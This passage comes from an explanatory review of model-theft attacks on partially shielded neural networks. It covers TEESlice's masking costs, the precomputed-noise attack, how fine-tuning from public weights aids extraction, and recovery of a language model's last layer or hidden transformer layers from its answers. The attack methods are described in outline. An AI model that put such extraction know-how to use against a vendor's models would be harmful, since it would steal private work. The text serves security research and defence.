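The result also depends on which cases are tested. It is reported alongside curves for CIFAR-100, where four of the five TEESlice copies in the main experiments were less accurate than the black-box ones. Across all 20 cases, the attack on TEESlice produced the more accurate copy in 15, including the nine with the largest differences. The same test on those 20 pairs gives a *p*-value of about 0.01. This figure also needs caution, because the cases share tasks and a backbone and so aren't independent, but it suggests that TEESlice comes close to the black-box level without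 quite matching it.

### The cost in accuracy and speed

TEESlice avoids most of the 34% loss of accuracy that Zhang and colleagues measured for eNNclave, which also exposes only public weights. The version of eNNclave they tested had a single private layer at the end of the network. A larger private part would presumably lose less. The public layers were trained for a different task and may discard details that the vendor's task needs. A private layer at the end can't recover those details, whereas TEESlice's private slices can correct the public layers' outputs much earlier in the network.

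TEESlice reduced accuracy by an average of 0.34%, excluding AlexNet, which the ResNet18 backbone mostly outperformed. The loss was larger for a vendor who would have used ResNet18 anyway. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 79.94% to 76.79%, and on three of the four tasks the loss exceeded the design's intended 1% limit.

On a desktop computer with Intel SGX and a consumer GPU, TEESlice classified 41 to 86 pictures per second, compared with 1.6 to 7.7 under full shielding and 103 to 495 for the unprotected models. Zhang and colleagues report an average speed-up of 18.37 times over full shielding, but VGG16 accounts for much of that average. Its speed-up was 27 to 47 times, partly because TEESlice replaced a large network with a much lighter one. The speed-up for AlexNet and ResNet18 was 6 to 13 times.

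Making the slices even smaller would have a limited effect because they took 40% of the running time. Moving data between the processors took 36%, and the non-linear steps took 21%.

### Masks that work only once

The values passing between the processors have to stay secret, because an attacker who could read a slice's inputs and outputs could work out its weights. TEESlice therefore uses a *one-time pad*, a random mask that the secure hardware adds to the values and never reuses.

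Suppose a backbone layer computes $2x_1 + 3x_2$ and the real input is $(5, 7)$. All the arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by a prime number, here 101. The secure hardware adds the mask $(60, 98)$ to the input and sends the GPU $(65, 4)$, since $7 + 98 = 105$ leaves a remainder of 4. The GPU returns $2 \times 65 + 3 \times 4 = 142$, which leaves 41. The mask contributes $2 \times 60 + 3 \times 98 = 414$, which leaves 10. Subtracting this gives $41 - 10 = 31$, the correct output. The numbers sent to the GPU reveal nothing about the input, because every possible input is equally compatible with them.

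Computing the mask's contribution takes as much work as computing the layer itself, so somebody has to do it in advance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the vendor could do it, or the secure hardware could when the device is idle. Their speed measurements don't include this work.

Several reviewers of the paper questioned the security and practicality of these masks. They worried that a heavily used device would run out of them, adding overhead that the measurements don't include. Zhang and colleagues replied that masks are provably secure if the device never reuses them, and that it can request a new batch from the vendor when fewer than 5% are left. The reviewers accepted the paper on the grounds that nobody had decisively shown such schemes to be insecure or impractical.

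The reply on security is convincing, but whether the reply on practicality holds depends on the product. By a rough estimate, ResNet18's linear layers compute about 600,000 values for one small CIFAR picture, and the secure hardware needs a stored mask contribution for each value. At three or four bytes per value, that is about 2 MB per picture, so after two dozen pictures the vendor would have sent more data than the whole network contains. This could be acceptable for an app that checks a face a few times a day, but a camera that processes 30 pictures per second would need about 60 MB every second.

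If the secure hardware prepares the masks itself, it does nearly as much work per picture as under full shielding, but does it earlier. Doing the work earlier helps a device with long idle periods but not one that runs all day.

### Precomputed noise

Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, showed that it is insecure to store a small set of masks with their contributions and mix them in new random proportions each time. This shortcut takes little compute and never produces the same mask twice, but mixtures of ten stored masks vary in only ten directions, whatever the proportions. An attacker who observes enough of them can identify those directions and filter the masks out.

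They demonstrated this on simulations of two systems, one modelled on TransLinkGuard and the other on the part of SOTER that checks the GPU's results. In the first, they recovered the secret shuffle for one layer of a language model with eight billion weights in about six minutes. Storing more masks slowed the attack but did not stop it. Unlike the attacks on disguised weights, this attack needs no public model.

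Saini and colleagues also measured the delay that might lead a designer to use stored masks. With the same language model, a user waited 187 seconds for the first piece of the answer when the secure hardware computed fresh masks, and 3.6 seconds when it used a stored set.

The attack doesn't apply to TEESlice as Zhang and colleagues describe it, because TEESlice uses each mask only once. Saini and colleagues didn't test TEESlice, but they list it among the designs that would need a fixed set of masks to run efficiently at the scale of modern language models. If a vendor used a fixed set, the backbone would still reveal nothing private, but the attacker could see the values going into and out of the slices, which hold all the private training. As a safe alternative, Saini and colleagues suggest a trusted server that supplies single-use masks, much as Zhang and colleagues had proposed to their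 reviewers. The device would then stop working if it ran out of masks and couldn't reach the server.

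## When does the attack lose its force?

The attack is strongest against a product that a vendor fine-tuned from a well-known public network. If the product wasn't derived from a public network, the attacker can't fill in hidden early or middle layers and can't unscramble most disguised weights, but can still replace a hidden last layer. The other assumptions matter less, because when one of them fails, the attacker usually needs only more inputs or more work. Zhang and colleagues tested few of these cases, so much of the evidence comes from related studies.

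### Networks trained from scratch

Every victim model in the main experiments started from a public model, so the results don't cover a vendor who trains a network from random weights. The benefit of training from random weights depends on which part of the network the vendor hides.

Hiding only the last layer, as DarkneTZ does, would do little to protect a network that wasn't built from a public pretrained model. The attack on DarkneTZ doesn't use public weights, so it should work just as well on such a network, as long as the attacker can work out the architecture.

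Serdab, Magnitude and SOTER would benefit more, because the attacker would have to fill the hidden places with fresh values or with layers from an unrelated network whose units are in a different order. Disguises would benefit too. An attacker could still remove ShadowNet's repeated masks, but would then have real filters and no reference for sorting them. Saini and colleagues' attack on precomputed masks is an exception because it never uses a public model.

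An attacker may still be able to get the weights of a private ancestor, though. Suppose a vendor builds two products from the same private base network and protects both with SOTER, which hides a random fifth of the layers. If each product hides four of its 21 layers, the two would on average have fewer than one hidden layer in common. An attacker who owned both could fill in most of the hidden layers in one from the other. This follows from the way SOTER chooses layers and isn't an experimental result.

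### Models inside Android apps

*Robustness of on-device Models* (2021) counts how many models in Android apps derive from public ones. It searched 62,822 apps and found 267 models in TensorFlow Lite, Google's format for phones. After excluding 182 identical models, it compared the remaining 85 with the public models on TensorFlow Hub, a download site. Of the 85, 52 (61.18%) were more than 80% similar to a public model.

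The similarity here is structural, so it mainly shows that the architectures matched. Two developers can train the same architecture separately and end up with incompatible weights. The figure therefore supports the assumption that the model uses a standard architecture more directly than the assumption that it started from public pretrained weights.

The count could be too low or too high. It covers one file format and one download site, so it misses ancestors published elsewhere. It also includes only readable models, so it probably underrepresents vendors willing to pay for secure hardware, who may also have invested more in an original network.

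The count is also five years old. In their 2026 survey, Huang and colleagues describe on-device models as increasingly common and list two more formats, CoreML and ExecuTorch. They list both the 2021 study and Deng and colleagues' *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps* (2022) under attacks that exploit a deployed model's similarity to a public one. They also list AdvDroid, from the 2022 study, as a method for extracting models from running apps.

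A model's public ancestor helps an attacker craft adversarial inputs even when none of the model's own weights are exposed. In *Robustness of on-device Models*, attackers who knew a model's ancestor were more than three times as successful with adversarial inputs as attackers who didn't. In *Smart App Attack*, Huang and Chen (2022) identified both the public model and the way the developer had adapted it, then built a similar model and used it to craft adversarial inputs. Shielding the whole network wouldn't remove this advantage, because the attacker could still download the ancestor.

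### The wrong ancestor or an unusual architecture

Zhang and colleagues gave every attacker the right public model. An attacker who picked the wrong one would fill the shielded part with weights in the wrong order, which could be as useless as random numbers. But the attacker could detect the mistake by comparing the public model with the exposed weights, and then try another model or start from fresh values.

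An unusual architecture hinders the attack more if the unusual part is shielded, because no public layer fits there and the attacker may not know what kind of layer is missing. They could still fill the gap with any trainable layer that accepts the incoming list of numbers and returns one of the right length. The copy can give the same answers without matching the vendor's exact design, but the replacement layer has to learn everything from the query answers.

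Developers often compress a model before shipping it on phones, a step the main experiments leave out. Huang and colleagues mention three common methods. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, clustering makes groups of weights share a value, and pruning removes weights. The training recipe that Zhang and colleagues give for their victim models includes none of these.

Quantisation alone should hardly matter. If eight bits cover the range from $-R$ to $R$ in 255 equal steps, rounding changes a weight by at most

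$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{2R}{255} \approx 0.004\,R,$$

or 0.4% of the largest possible weight. That is small compared with the changes that fine-tuning makes.

Pruning could be an obstacle. If the vendor removes 20 of the 64 filters in a hidden layer, the public layer no longer has the right shape, and the attacker would need to find out which 44 filters remain. If the next layer's weights are exposed, the attacker could perhaps do this by comparing them with the public model's, since they still include one set of input weights for each surviving filter. This comparison isn't possible if the neighbouring layers are hidden too.

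### Heavy fine-tuning

The attack seems to work even on heavily fine-tuned models. Zhang and colleagues trained their victim models for a long time at a high learning rate, and most of the attacks still succeeded. However, they gave every model the same amount of training, so their experiments can't show how the attack weakens as training continues.

Simple geometry suggests what would happen. Treat the weights of a hidden layer as an arrow, and suppose private training adds a change in an unrelated direction. Let $r$ be the length of that change divided by the length of the public arrow. The cosine between the public and the private weights is then $1/\sqrt{1 + r^2}$. Compared with filling the gap with zeros, the public weights remove this share of the squared error:

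$$1 - \frac{r^2}{1 + r^2} = \frac{1}{1 + r^2}.$$

| Private change, relative to the public weights | Cosine between public and private weights | Share of the squared error that public weights remove |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.96 | 92% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.45 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.32 | 10% |

The fine-tuned image networks that Neyshabur and colleagues measured had changed by about 0.3 to 0.4. If heavier training changed a network by 2 or 3, the public weights would be a poor replacement for missing ones. They could still help to sort shuffled weights, because the next-best match had an average cosine of only 0.20 in the language and image models that Wang and colleagues examined.

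Further training of the exposed layers also lets the attacker take more of the vendor's private work directly from them, which increases the attacker's advantage over a black-box attacker.

A vendor at the other extreme freezes the public weights and trains only a small private part. *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes a 2021 attack on BERT models of this kind. The attackers could effectively reconstruct a fine-tuned model from its answers by exploiting the structure of its last layer, without reading any private weights. Fine-tuning this light may leave an attacker so little to learn that even full shielding doesn't prevent a good copy. *Robustness of on-device Models* found a similar pattern with adversarial inputs, where the models closest to the pretrained models they came from were the least robust.

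### Enough answers, but from which inputs?

The limit on answers may be the least realistic of the assumptions, and it favours the vendor. A model on the attacker's own device has no server that counts requests. On the desktop computer that Zhang and colleagues used, a fully shielded ResNet18 classified 7.67 pictures per second and VGG16 classified 1.55. At those speeds, collecting answers takes this long:

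| Number of answers | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | about 1 minute | about 5 minutes |
| 30,000 | about 65 minutes | about 5.4 hours |

An attacker could collect even the larger number of answers in an afternoon. A vendor could make the secure hardware stop after a set number of inputs, but honest users would hit the limit too. A camera that processes 30 pictures per second would reach a limit of 500 in 17 seconds.

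Ordinary black-box theft becomes much more effective when an attacker has 30,000 suitable pictures, so the attacker may not need the exposed weights. This reduces the advantage of the attack on partial shielding but doesn't make the vendor's model any safer.

Finding suitable inputs is harder. The main experiments set the query budget as a share of the training data, which suggests that the queries were pictures similar to those the victim model was trained on. Photographs of animals and vehicles are easy to find, but to attack the skin-cancer app that Huang and colleagues use as an example, an attacker would need pictures of melanomas as well as healthy skin.

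Poor coverage limits the copy's accuracy. If the attacker's pictures produce only 60 of a classifier's 100 labels, a new last layer gets no training examples of the other 40. On a test set with equal numbers of each class, the copy's accuracy can't be much above 60%, however good the exposed layers are.

Earlier attacks worked with unrelated inputs, but under different conditions. Knockoff Nets succeeded with ImageNet pictures but collected far more answers. *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* describes a 2020 attack that sent random words to fine-tuned BERT models and trained equivalent models on the outputs. Neither result shows that 500 unrelated inputs and their labels would be enough for the attack on partial shielding.

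The attack's strength also depends on whether the model returns confidence scores or only labels. All 24 Android apps that Zhang and colleagues checked return only labels, but the scores may still be obtainable, because an attacker who controls the phone can read the memory of an app that doesn't use secure hardware.

"Label" also seems to be a loose description of what some of the 24 apps return. The list includes hand and motion trackers, which need to return positions, and text recognition, which returns strings of characters. These outputs contain more information than a single class label, so an attacker would probably need fewer queries against these apps than the single-label experiments suggest.

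### Language models built on open weights

How well the attack works on a language model depends mainly on where the model's weights came from. Huang and colleagues point to Gemma 4, a family of models from Google with two versions designed for phones. If a vendor fine-tunes one of these, the attacker can start from the same public model, which has exactly the right architecture.

The ancestor is even more useful for attacking a language model than an image classifier, whose last layer has no public version. A language model's last layer scores every *token* (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A fine-tuned model usually keeps its ancestor's tokens, so the attacker can fill in a hidden last layer from the public file.

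A language model's answer is also longer than an image classifier's label. Each token comes from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 and carries at most $\log_2 100{,}000$, or about 16.6 bits, so 500 answers of 100 tokens each carry at most about 830,000 bits. The labels for 500 CIFAR-100 pictures carry at most about 3,300 bits. Real text is predictable and carries much less than the maximum, but the difference is still large.

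### Language models trained privately

Models such as GPT-4 weren't built from public pretrained weights, so an attacker has nothing to substitute for the shielded weights. This doesn't always protect the last layer. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes how to recover it from a model that runs entirely on its owner's servers.

The attack uses the shape of the layer. Let $a$ be the list of $h$ numbers that enters the last layer, and $W$ a table with one row for each token. The scores are

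$$z = W a .$$

A model may have 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary but only a few thousand numbers in $a$. Every list of scores is a weighted sum of the same $h$ columns of $W$. An attacker who collects more than $h$ lists can find $h$ by counting the independent directions among them, and can also work out the space that the columns span.

The answers alone don't determine $W$ completely. For any invertible table $G$,

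$$W a = (W G)(G^{-1} a),$$

so a model with last layer $WG$ and suitably adjusted inputs would give the same scores. If the layers before it were exposed, as with DarkneTZ, the attacker could read $a$ directly and this ambiguity would disappear.

The attack works if a service reveals the probabilities of all tokens or lets customers raise and lower the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers extracted the last layer from OpenAI models with the company's permission, and OpenAI helped confirm that the method worked. A product that returns only finished text reveals much less of the information the attack uses. The attack also recovers only one layer, which is far from a working copy of the model.

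### Which hidden transformer layers resist best?

Some vendors want to keep a few layers of a language model secret and give customers the rest to adapt on their own machines. Researchers call such a model *semi-open*. The attacker trains replacements for the secret layers on the model's answers, a method called distillation.

Huang, Li and colleagues, in *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, found that hiding the top layer, next to the output, fails even for large language models. The attacker can train a replacement that makes the copy functionally equivalent to the original. Hiding the same number of layers at the bottom, near the input, gave better protection. (Hanbo Huang, who led this work, is not the Yujin Huang who led the survey of mobile AI.)

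An earlier version of the study, *Archilles’ Heel in Semi-open LLMs* (2024), explains the difference with a *transition layer*. An error in a replacement before this layer will probably ruin the copy, while an error after it has only a limited effect. A simple calculation, which is not the proof in the study, shows why position could matter so much. Suppose a network has 32 layers and each one makes an incoming error 10% larger. A 1% error in the output of the first layer passes through 31 more layers and grows to

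$$1\% \times 1.1^{31} \approx 19\% .$$

The same error four layers from the end grows to only about 1.5%.

*Enhancing the Resilience of LLMs Against Grey-box Extractions*, a related paper, proves that a transition layer exists, but only for an infinitely deep transformer. Real models have a few dozen layers, so a vendor has to find the transition layer by experiment. *On-Premises LLM Deployment Demands a Middle Path*, another version of the same work, reports that securing a few well-chosen layers resists distillation about as well as securing the whole model. These papers are too closely related to count as separate confirmations.

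The result seems to contradict the image experiments, in which a vendor who hid the first layers had to shield more of the computation, on average, than one who hid the last. Much of the difference is probably because the public ancestor gave the attacker on Serdab a good starting point for the early layers.

If this is right, hiding the bottom layers is good advice for a privately trained language model but risky for one fine-tuned from open weights. An attacker who has those weights may start with errors so small that their growth through the network does little harm to the attack. A direct test would attack the same fine-tuned model twice, starting once from newly initialized bottom layers and once from those of the public pretrained model.

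### Realism of the evidence

Zhang and colleagues defend their attacker as realistic and say that its access to public data and models matches earlier research. The comparison is weak support because the earlier research has the same weakness. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and found that only a small minority explicitly stated what the attacker was assumed to know and be able to do, and some of those never tested the attacker they had described. Huang and colleagues likewise conclude that many attacks on mobile AI depend on strong assumptions about how developers deploy their models.

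However, some of the assumptions make the attacker weaker than a real one. The attacker in the main experiments gets few answers from the model, sees only labels and doesn't attack the secure hardware. So removing every unrealistic assumption wouldn't necessarily make partial shielding look safer.

The small size of the tested classifiers was a more serious limitation in 2023 than it is now. Wang and colleagues' later attack on SOTER succeeded on transformers, even though it had to deal with both hidden and disguised weights. But even the largest transformer they tested was small for a language model, and they measured success on individual classification tasks.

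For a product with one job, such as sorting faces or reading identity cards, accuracy on that job is the right measure of a copy. A general assistant has to write, translate, summarise and follow instructions it hasn't seen before. Because a shielded layer affects every task, a few hundred answers about film reviews could repair a copy's performance on film reviews but leave damage elsewhere.

The copy might also keep most of those other abilities, because it contains most of the victim's weights. Huang, Li and colleagues' finding of functional equivalence suggests this for a replaced top layer. Oliynyk and colleagues caution that studies of model theft outside image classification are still too scattered to support general conclusions. Testing a rebuilt assistant on abilities that the attacker's queries did not involve would show how much of the original the attacker had taken.
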